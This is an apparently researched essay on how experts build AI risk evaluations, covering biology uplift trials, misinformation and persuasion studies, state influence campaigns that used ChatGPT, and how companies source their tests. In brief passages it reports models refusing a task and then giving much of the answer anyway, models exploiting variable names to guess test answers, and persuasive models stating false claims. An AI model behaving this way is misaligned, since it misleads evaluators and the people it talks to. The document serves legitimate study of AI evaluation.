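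AI models help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than the internet alone does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks, including VCT, the pathogen test, World-Class Biology and ABC-Bench. Those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

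The results look different in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory four hours a day, five days a week. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group any biology or gave them a protocol, and they had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

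The five tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central ones. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI models also tended to get further before they failed.

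The trial provides little evidence about moderate effects because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. After the trial, they used a statistical model to pool all five tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. A fourfold improvement, like the one on computer tasks, looks unlikely for the models of that time.

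Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from how experts write benchmarks. Virologists use technical language in their questions and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details matter or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Authors who want to know what a model would do for a beginner should therefore write some questions the way a beginner would, and they can find examples in the trial's chat records.

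For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the novices' chat records and laboratory notebooks. They found a cause of failure other than a lack of tacit knowledge. One task began with choosing DNA fragments, which requires analysis on a computer and no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. The notebooks show that only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

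Models often gave wrong advice about this choice in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio has an interest in this conclusion, because the trial cast doubt on what scores on its benchmark mean. The 41 per cent may also be too optimistic for novices in general, because the people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the notebooks are direct evidence of what people did, and they show that hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

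Reflection AI ran a smaller study in 2026 without a laboratory. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. Outside specialists helped write the marking scheme and left out several key points so that it would not be a hazard. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the study had no group without AI, so it can compare the two models but can't measure how much either one helps.

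### When models outscore the authors

All the question benchmarks above depend on somebody knowing the right answers. Seth Donoughe, who directed SecureBio's AI group until 2026, thinks biologists may soon be unable to provide them. Donoughe describes existing benchmarks as pieces of expert knowledge that one group of scientists writes down and another group checks. Once models are better than the most capable scientists, neither group can supply the right answers, so the benchmark can't distinguish a very good model from an even better one.

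The VCT scores don't show that biology has reached this point. The virologists who averaged 22 per cent were working alone on other people's questions, while the question writers were writing about experiments they knew and had reviewers check their answers. A model can beat almost every virologist who takes the test and still get half the questions wrong, and the best open-weight models get nearly half wrong.

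Errors in the answer key will matter more as scores rise. SecureBio noticed in 2025 that models consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions. Suppose that 14 of the 279 answers in the new version's key are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95 per cent, and a weaker model that shared the experts' mistakes could beat it. Errors on this scale hardly affect the ranking of models that score around 50 per cent, but they could decide the ranking of models that score around 90 per cent.

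Donoughe's proposed solution is to ask a model to predict the result of an unpublished experiment, and then compare the prediction with what happened. This works even if no expert could have predicted the result. OpenAI has started to do this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several prediction tests alongside a virology troubleshooting test.

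This does avoid the problem, but whoever writes such a test needs a laboratory, or colleagues who will share results before publication, and results accumulate slowly. If each of the 21 results counted as one yes-or-no prediction, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time could easily score anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent by chance. For the most dangerous questions, the experiment itself would be dangerous, so these tests would need harmless proxies too, and biologists to validate them. Donoughe also accepts that experiments can't quickly settle the value of a new idea, a theory or a choice of research direction.

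Some evidence suggests that experts still make those choices better. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports a similar weakness on tasks that require tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer.

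Both findings are limited because LabBench bases its criteria on what the laboratory decided, so an agent that thought of a better experiment would lose marks. The scores show that models don't yet choose as experts do, but they don't show that experts choose better.

The case for keeping experts is stronger for deciding what to test. Biosecurity experts picked the organisms for the pathogen test, and SecureBio decided which parts of virology were too hazardous to include in VCT. A high score on someone else's questions is no evidence that a model can make those decisions well. The decisions also involve a judgement about acceptable risk, and a person or institution has to be accountable for it.

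Donoughe also claims that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He writes that SecureBio has found scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. The VCT baseline fits the first two points. The test as a whole fits the third, because dozens of virologists turned laboratory experience into written questions. Donoughe still calls the matter an open empirical question, and his conclusion covers scientists' cognitive work but not their manual work.

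In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), with other SecureBio scientists, distinguish basic laboratory skills from expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure that no document describes. They think a novice can learn the basic skills in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that expert judgement takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't require it. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives this some support. Its planners had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone.

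The same trial is also the best evidence against relying on benchmark scores, because models that beat most virologists on VCT did not help novices finish the work. Mueller and Donoughe themselves say it is still unclear how scores translate into real-world risk. Another laboratory trial, with current models, would help show how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from inexperience. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

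## How experts write misinformation evaluations

Thurnherr and colleagues name misinformation as the other field where writing even a simple benchmark can take extensive knowledge. It calls for a wider mix of people than virology does, because a test could measure four things: whether a model answers honest questions with falsehoods, writes falsehoods on request, changes people's minds with its writing, or helps someone run an influence campaign. An influence campaign is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics, usually by people who hide who they are.

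| What the test measures | How | Who needs to help write it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods | Ask factual questions and check the answers | Fact-checkers, journalists, regional specialists |
| Writing falsehoods on request | Ask for false stories and count refusals | People who know what propagandists ask for |
| Persuading people | Measure opinions or behaviour with and without the model | Political scientists, psychologists |
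| Helping a campaign | Compare the model's help with what real campaigns need | Investigators of influence campaigns, regional specialists |

Much fact-checking depends on local knowledge. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, Russian operators released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off the water in La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it. A reporter in La Paz could probably judge how plausible that story was, unlike a specialist in American elections.

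Testing whether a model will write falsehoods on request takes the least specialist knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a similar test. The institute and its government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without auditors noticing, and reworded them to make a large set. A language model then sorted the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The same method would work for requests for fake news stories, but it would show only whether the model complied, not whether the stories could fool anyone.

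### From expert interviews to an automated judge

A model's answer about the news can get every fact right and still mislead, for example by relying on a government's propaganda outlet or by presenting one side's framing as neutral. Spotting this takes experience, so Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI have experts set the standards for an automated judge. They tried this method on AI models' answers about politics and current events.

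They began by interviewing senior people from fields such as intelligence, journalism and law, who all looked at the same AI-written answers and explained what they thought of each. The interviewers asked them which details they had noticed and what comparisons they were making, much as researchers had with the neonatal nurses.

A small group at the company then turned the interviews into written standards. The standard for source quality sorts each source a model cites into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and separately flags state-controlled outlets. Russia's RT is flagged, but the BBC is not, because it is editorially independent despite its public funding. A formula combines the source type and the flag into a score from 0 to 100.

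Neutrality was harder to write down. The experts settled on a flowchart that starts with the type of request. If the user asks for the case for one side, the model counts as neutral if it argues that side faithfully and fails if it refuses. If the question contains a false premise, the model has to correct it without overcorrecting.

Other experts, such as tenured scholars and journalists who had covered one subject for decades, then built the reference set by using the standards to label answers from AI models. Two experts labelled each item without seeing the other's labels, and a senior expert settled disagreements. When informed people disagreed more deeply, the company asked a larger group and, if necessary, took a majority vote.

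Finally, engineers built the judge, which uses a language model for steps that need judgement and ordinary code for steps such as adding up scores. They adjusted it until its labels matched the experts' about as well as the experts matched each other, or until it stopped improving. They did not change the standards to suit the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues then tested the experts and the judge on answers they had set aside.

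They measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which the UK institute also uses to check its automated grading:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two experts each flag 10 of 150 sources as state-controlled, with 7 in common, they disagree on 6 sources, or 4 per cent. Because the flag is rare, two people who each flagged 10 sources at random would disagree on only about 12.5 per cent. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/12.5, or 0.68. If each expert had flagged half the sources, the same 6 disagreements would give an alpha of 0.92.

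For the judge, they used F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the sources deserving a flag that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a judge flags 10 sources, 8 of them correctly, and misses 4 that it should have flagged, it has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73.

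| Standard | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Only the experts' agreement on political lean missed the company's targets, which were an alpha of at least 0.67 and an F1 above 0.70. The F1 figures give more weight to common labels. If the six types of source count equally, the judge's score drops from 0.81 to 0.75, which means it does worse on some of the rarer types.

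Forum AI also had two AI coding agents write their own rubrics for source quality, with example answers but no expert labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts about which sources were bad and 0 is chance, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 and the agents scored 0.03 and 0.30. The gap is less impressive than it looks because Forum AI marked the agents against standards they had never seen. A model evidently can't guess what the panel thinks, but the panel could still be wrong. Even the expert-guided judge agreed only loosely with the experts on the sourcing of whole answers, with a correlation of 0.37.

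The company has a commercial interest in these results because it sells evaluations, some of them tailored to particular customers. Goldfarb and colleagues make the usual point that AI companies have conflicts of interest. They also argue that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the criteria, which leaves the work to outside experts like their own. They offer no evidence for this claim about regulators, and researchers at a government institute have helped to run some of the largest experiments in the field.

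### Measuring people instead of writing an answer key

To find out how persuasive a chatbot is, experts have to let people talk to it and measure what those people think afterwards, because they can't tell from a transcript. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, which lists influence on people among its six risk areas and has hired social scientists as well as biologists.

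Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

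In a separate experiment published in *Nature*, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Opinions of a well-known candidate may be harder to shift than opinions on a policy.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion strategies taken from existing research. Two well-known ones, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (using sympathetic listening and personal stories), did worse than the bare instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point. If political psychologists had written an answer key that rewarded these techniques, less persuasive conversations would have received high marks.

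The experiments still needed experts, but for other jobs. Social scientists had to choose issues on which opinion could move in either direction, balance left and right, and check whether people who dropped out had distorted the results. The models made 466,769 checkable claims. A separate language model process rated their accuracy, and professional fact-checkers rated a sample to see whether the automated ratings could be trusted. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84.

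Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. A model that gives as many facts as it can probably just gets more of them wrong.

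Choosing what to measure also takes expertise. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 people talk with AI models about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Using facts and evidence was one of the best ways to change attitudes, but it came last of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

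The researchers found no correlation between the two kinds of effect. They compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, an institute that measures only attitudes could misjudge which models to worry about.

Both sets of experiments used paid participants, and it is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. Experiments on this scale are also slow. The first set ran from December 2024 to May 2025, but evaluators may have only a few days with a model before its release.

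### Who decides what is true or fair

Misinformation evaluations require less secrecy than virology evaluations. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and materials, while the AI Security Institute's research agenda leaves out the details of its work on science that people could misuse. Forum AI keeps its test questions private, but its purpose is to stop AI companies from tuning their models to them. Experts are also easier to find. SecureBio needed people who had worked with particular laboratory methods, whereas a misinformation test can draw on a much larger pool of journalists, fact-checkers and academics, although there may be few for any one country or language.

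Agreeing on the right answer is harder. Virologists can often settle an argument about a failed experiment by running it again, but no experiment shows whether an answer about immigration is neutral. Experts in neutrality therefore lack the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think reliable intuition requires. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

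Experts who write the answer key for a misinformation evaluation can also expect accusations of political bias. A fact-checker's politics could affect which claims they choose to check, whereas politics has no bearing on a virologist's knowledge of cell culture. In the United States, suspicions of bias have contributed to cuts in government funding for misinformation research.

Forum AI tries to deal with this by choosing experts with opposing politics and appointing a bipartisan advisory board that includes former politicians. One reason to do this is that people will ignore a panel's findings, however careful, if they think it belongs to the other side. A mixed panel may also do better work, because standards that both sides accept are less likely to reflect one side's preferences, and conservatives and progressives are each quick to notice wording that favours the other.

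The objection is that a politically balanced panel can still be wrong. Suppose half of a panel believes a false claim about vaccines. A majority vote could go either way, and a compromise label such as "disputed" would be wrong. Forum AI's standards count it as a failure when a model treats a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one, but a panel can apply that rule only if its members agree on which claims have strong support. Choosing members because they disagree about politics makes such agreement less likely on politically charged claims, which often matter most.

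This objection is much stronger for facts than for fairness. Mixed panels could sensibly judge framing, while fact-checkers and subject specialists judge factual claims and have to record their evidence in the answer key. Kahn and Kohli do not settle how to resolve disagreements between experts, but they suggest that deferring to one type of expert may sometimes be right. Forum AI already has separate standards for neutrality and factual accuracy, but it has published results only for neutrality and source quality. Its test of factual accuracy, the part closest to misinformation, is therefore still unproven.

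What counts as an opposing view also depends on the country. Forum AI's measure of political lean covers only the American left and right. Johnson also describes a false story that Russian operators spread in Ecuador, which claimed that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Forum AI's measure would be little help with that story.

### What only AI companies can see

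Outside investigators can study a campaign's published posts and articles. An AI company can also read what the people running the campaign typed into its chatbot. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had banned.

The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The chats covered pay scales, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, so OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled it. The center's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and they produced most of its research. Someone who looked only at its publications would have seen original work by real researchers.

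Operators had left this kind of record before. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the people running an earlier campaign used OpenAI's tools to write a performance review of it.

Such reports need checking because operators want to impress their bosses. OpenAI looked for public evidence of the successes the Russians reported and found that they had taken credit for some events they did not cause. Other claims had better support. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entry.

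Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and prepare pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of impact. Johnson writes that few campaigns score above 2.

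OpenAI's findings suggest that a test of whether a model helps with influence campaigns should measure whether it can turn a weak draft into an article that an editor would accept. An outsider might start with fake social media comments, which achieved little here. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian campaign would have struggled to produce such an article a few years ago. Working editors could judge articles that people had written with and without the model, without knowing which were which.

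Investigators with access to company data still need other expertise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with ChatGPT accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel. The institute's articles had not come from ChatGPT, so investigators had to examine them by other means. Of the 36 articles they sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article called a German government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" is Russian for traffic light, which suggested that someone had translated the text from a Slavic language. Investigators could notice this without account data, but they needed to know about languages and German politics.

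Outsiders can also add to what a company publishes. OpenAI did not name the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, but NBC News traced at least 21 of the articles to the Middle East Monitor, a site based in Britain. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI companies should report on such campaigns routinely, because they can see activity that social media platforms and governments may not.

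For now, each company decides which campaigns to publish and how much detail to give, even though the reports concern misuse of its own product. It also knows only about the operators it catches. Linvill thinks that using AI as a shortcut helped to expose the Russians, so more careful operators may be missing from the reports. Some operators also spread their work across several companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be other companies' video models. And no company can monitor people who download a model and run it on their own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues took one such model, small enough to run on a laptop, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of its replies. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

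## Who has the expertise, and how companies and independent organisations acquire it

Several kinds of organisation have part of what an AI risk evaluation needs, but hardly any have all of it. AI companies know the most about elicitation (getting the best performance out of a model), and only they can see how people use their products. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a typical division of work in 2026. OpenAI suggested elicitation techniques, while SecureBio chose the methods and supplied experts in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics.

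Universities employ many of the scientists who know why experiments fail. They also have unpublished results, which are useful for tests because no model can have seen them in training. Government laboratories have classified information and knowledge of weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues say that private organisations struggle to develop evaluations with classified material at scale, and that in some areas of national security they can't use the most sensitive material at all.

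Specialist non-profits know how to turn scientists' knowledge into tests. They are small, and most concentrate on one field or one type of evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has 15 to 20. All the private evaluators that the paper found are in the United States or Britain. In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for independent testing. Of the founders that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists, only SecureBio specialises in biology, although RAND also has biosecurity researchers.

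Recruitment firms such as Mercor find scientists, doctors and lawyers who will write and grade material for AI companies by the hour. These firms can find many biologists quickly, but the client still has to tell them what to write and be able to recognise a bad question.

Thurnherr and colleagues consider few people proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations, but they don't say how many. The number would depend on what counts as developing. SecureBio found dozens of virologists to write questions, many of them through cold emails, so people who can write a good question with guidance are not especially rare. People who can decide what a test should measure, guide the virologists and check the result are probably much rarer. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports a similar shortage of people who can test AI systems built for biology, such as those that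 design proteins. Most people with these skills are still training in universities or earn high salaries elsewhere.

### Where two AI companies got their biology tests

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The table covers the automated biology tests in two cards from the second half of 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It leaves out two tests that OpenAI is retiring.

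| Company | Test | Source of the biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | SecureBio |
| OpenAI | Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory; OpenAI rewrote the questions |
| OpenAI | Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | Joint work with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy |
| OpenAI | Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | Scientists with PhDs, working for OpenAI's project |
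| OpenAI | Whether altered viral shells assemble | Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company |
| OpenAI | Effects of mutations on a human protein | Unpublished data from Velocity Bio, a drug discovery company |
| OpenAI | How well coronaviruses enter cells | Unpublished data from an academic |
| OpenAI | How a virus of bacteria evolves | Unpublished data from scientific collaborators |
| Anthropic | Two long virology tasks | Joint work with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science |
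| Anthropic | Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |
| Anthropic | Evading DNA suppliers' safety checks | SecureBio |
| Anthropic | Designing RNA sequences | Dyno Therapeutics |
| Anthropic | Whether altered viral shells assemble | Dyno Therapeutics |

Only the test on unpublished protocols seems to have been developed mainly by OpenAI itself. OpenAI asked scientists to write down 52 procedures they had personally used, and to change several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake and its result. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more took the test to provide a baseline.

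SecureBio or Dyno helped with all five of Anthropic's tests and two of OpenAI's. The overlap is larger than the table shows, because Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific's business in 2024.

OpenAI relies much less on outsiders where its own staff are the domain experts. To test whether GPT-6 Astra could speed up AI research, the company used 41 bugs from its own experiments that had each taken its researchers hours or days to fix. For cybersecurity, it used four public benchmarks and two tests it built itself, and its own specialists supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system. Engineering skill and money are evidently not enough to make a company write its own biology tests.

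### What each route costs

Hiring a biologist is the most direct way to gain expertise, and biologists usually cost much less than AI engineers. A company can fill a post in months, but one virologist knows only some methods. Staff biologists are most useful for deciding what to test, finding the right outsiders and checking the outsiders' work. They can also test models directly. Anthropic recently asked scientists on its fellowship programme to try to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1, so it could see how much the model helped. The fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

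A developer can also pay outside experts for each question. If a virologist takes four hours to write a question, two reviewers spend an hour each on it, and all three charge $100 an hour, each submission costs $600. SecureBio kept 322 of a little over 500 submitted questions. At that acceptance rate, each finished question would cost more than $900 and the whole set about $300,000, before staff salaries. The human baseline costs extra. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to study how virologists do on the test when working as a group.

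Experts paid by the question leave once they have handed in their work, and take what they learned with them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that domain experts work with government institutes on risk models, benchmarks and standards, rather than only giving one-off consultations.

A buyer that commissions a whole test doesn't have to manage the experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has done this twice through its AI Safety Fund. According to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the fund supported SecureBio's virology test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats by Nemesys Insights. A new test can take more than a year to develop, but a company that licenses a finished one can use it almost at once.

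Suppliers sometimes have data that others couldn't collect quickly, even with plenty of money. Dyno, for example, has given its RNA design task to 57 people since 2018, apparently job candidates, and Anthropic can compare its models' results with all of theirs. A competitor starting today would need years to collect a similar baseline.

Buyers may learn little from a test that someone else built, and outsiders may learn even less. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that very little is known about the quality of most unpublished biological evaluations because companies describe their methods and results vaguely. Secrecy can be justified when a question contains dangerous information, but it could also let a poor test stay in use for a long time.

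The remaining way to acquire expertise is practice. SecureBio tested at least four OpenAI models before release between April and October 2026. It had access to GPT-5.5 for one week. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking to the model, and other staff ran the automated tests. They noticed that the model sometimes refused a task and then gave much of the answer as part of a supposedly safer alternative. An evaluator who counted every refusal as a failure to help would have missed this.

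OpenAI's staff have learned similar lessons. They read transcripts of one of the tests OpenAI is retiring and found that some versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that each set of five proteins contained only one right answer. They also have to decide how to score refusals. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scores 63 per cent if refusals count as wrong and 90 per cent if they count as right. It would score about 86 per cent if they were left out, as SecureBio does. OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80 per cent, so the model falls below it only if refusals count as wrong. OpenAI counts them as right because it would rather overestimate what the model can do than underestimate it.

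Evaluators can get this kind of practice before a model's release only if a company gives them access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Organisations that already have access therefore keep improving, while newcomers find it hard to start.

AI models may make some expertise easier to obtain. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, gave five biologists 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, each working with an expert in language models. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. An organisation with a few general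 biologists and a strong model may therefore be able to do more than its staff's expertise suggests. However, five teams is a very small sample, and the specialists noticed technical problems that the model had missed, such as a conflict between two resistance genes. The answer key for a troubleshooting test depends on that kind of detail.

### How SecureBio grew

SecureBio was already a biosecurity organisation when AI companies began asking for help understanding what their models could do in biology. Its executive director, Ben Mueller, describes what followed in his post with Donoughe. In February 2024, Mueller first spoke with Donoughe, then a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago who had spent his career on evolutionary and cell biology. Götting, the virologist, joined that spring. They published the Virology Capabilities Test about 14 months after that first conversation, and built a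 network of outside experts who now contribute to other tests.

In 2025, SecureBio's AI team tripled in size. Mueller and Donoughe report that it received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and more grants from the Frontier Model Forum. It also began licensing its tests to several AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all cited its work in system cards or risk policies. The team won a research contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a share of a European Commission contract. Over three years, SecureBio will supply the Commission with existing tests, write new ones and run human baselines. Mueller now says that all the frontier AI companies and all the major government AI agencies work with the team.

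This is good evidence that a private organisation can build expertise quickly, but only in test design. SecureBio learned this in those 14 months, but it started with knowledge of biosecurity, customers waiting for a product and a funder willing to pay for it. Much of the virology came from outside scientists who had already spent years in laboratories. An organisation that knew nothing about biology would probably need longer, if only because it wouldn't know which scientists to ask.

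SecureBio works more closely with AI companies than it planned to for at least one of its tests. On an undated project page, it says the test is mainly for government agencies and non-governmental organisations, and that it will withhold the underlying data from AI developers. Selling tests to developers brings in money and gets the tests used before models are released, but it makes SecureBio partly dependent on the companies whose models it assesses.

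To limit the risk, SecureBio has published rules for its work. It accepts money from companies for some assessments, discloses this, and never lets payment depend on the result. Companies may see a report early and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the test. SecureBio has published results that a client would not have liked, including that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

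The rules deal less well with a conflict that doesn't involve payment. SecureBio gives AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics, which several have used to filter their training data, and then tests models for dangerous biological knowledge. If it left an important topic off its lists, it might leave the same topic out of its tests.

### Relying on one supplier

A shared supplier has advantages. Two companies that use the same questions can compare their models, and both benefit when the test improves. SecureBio also helped write the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions. A small supplier in a crowded market would have found it harder to gain that influence.

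But companies that share a supplier also share its mistakes. Anthropic considers a virology score notable if it reaches 22.1 per cent, the average score of 36 virologists SecureBio recruited. OpenAI uses 31 per cent, its estimate of what the top fifth of the same group achieved. If those virologists happened to be unusually weak, both thresholds are too low. That would make little difference for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1, which score above 55 per cent, but it could have changed the conclusion for an earlier model that scored close to the experts.

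A company also learns less from an outside check that uses the same questions as its own. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 per cent on the virology test when OpenAI ran it and 57.8 per cent when SecureBio ran it separately. The close match suggests that OpenAI ran the test properly, but it is not evidence that the questions measure the right thing.

A company that buys tests can sometimes catch the supplier's errors. Anthropic plans to stop using SecureBio's test of whether a model can get DNA past the safety checks of companies that sell it, after finding that the automatic scoring could reject designs that might work and pass others that would not produce a functioning virus. Noticing a problem like this takes biologists, so a company that buys all its tests still needs to employ some.

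SecureBio also depends on a few funders, mainly AI companies, their industry body and Coefficient Giving. If one of them changed its priorities, tests that several companies and governments use could go out of date. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues more generally that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of AI companies, and that this could let the industry shape what evaluators do.

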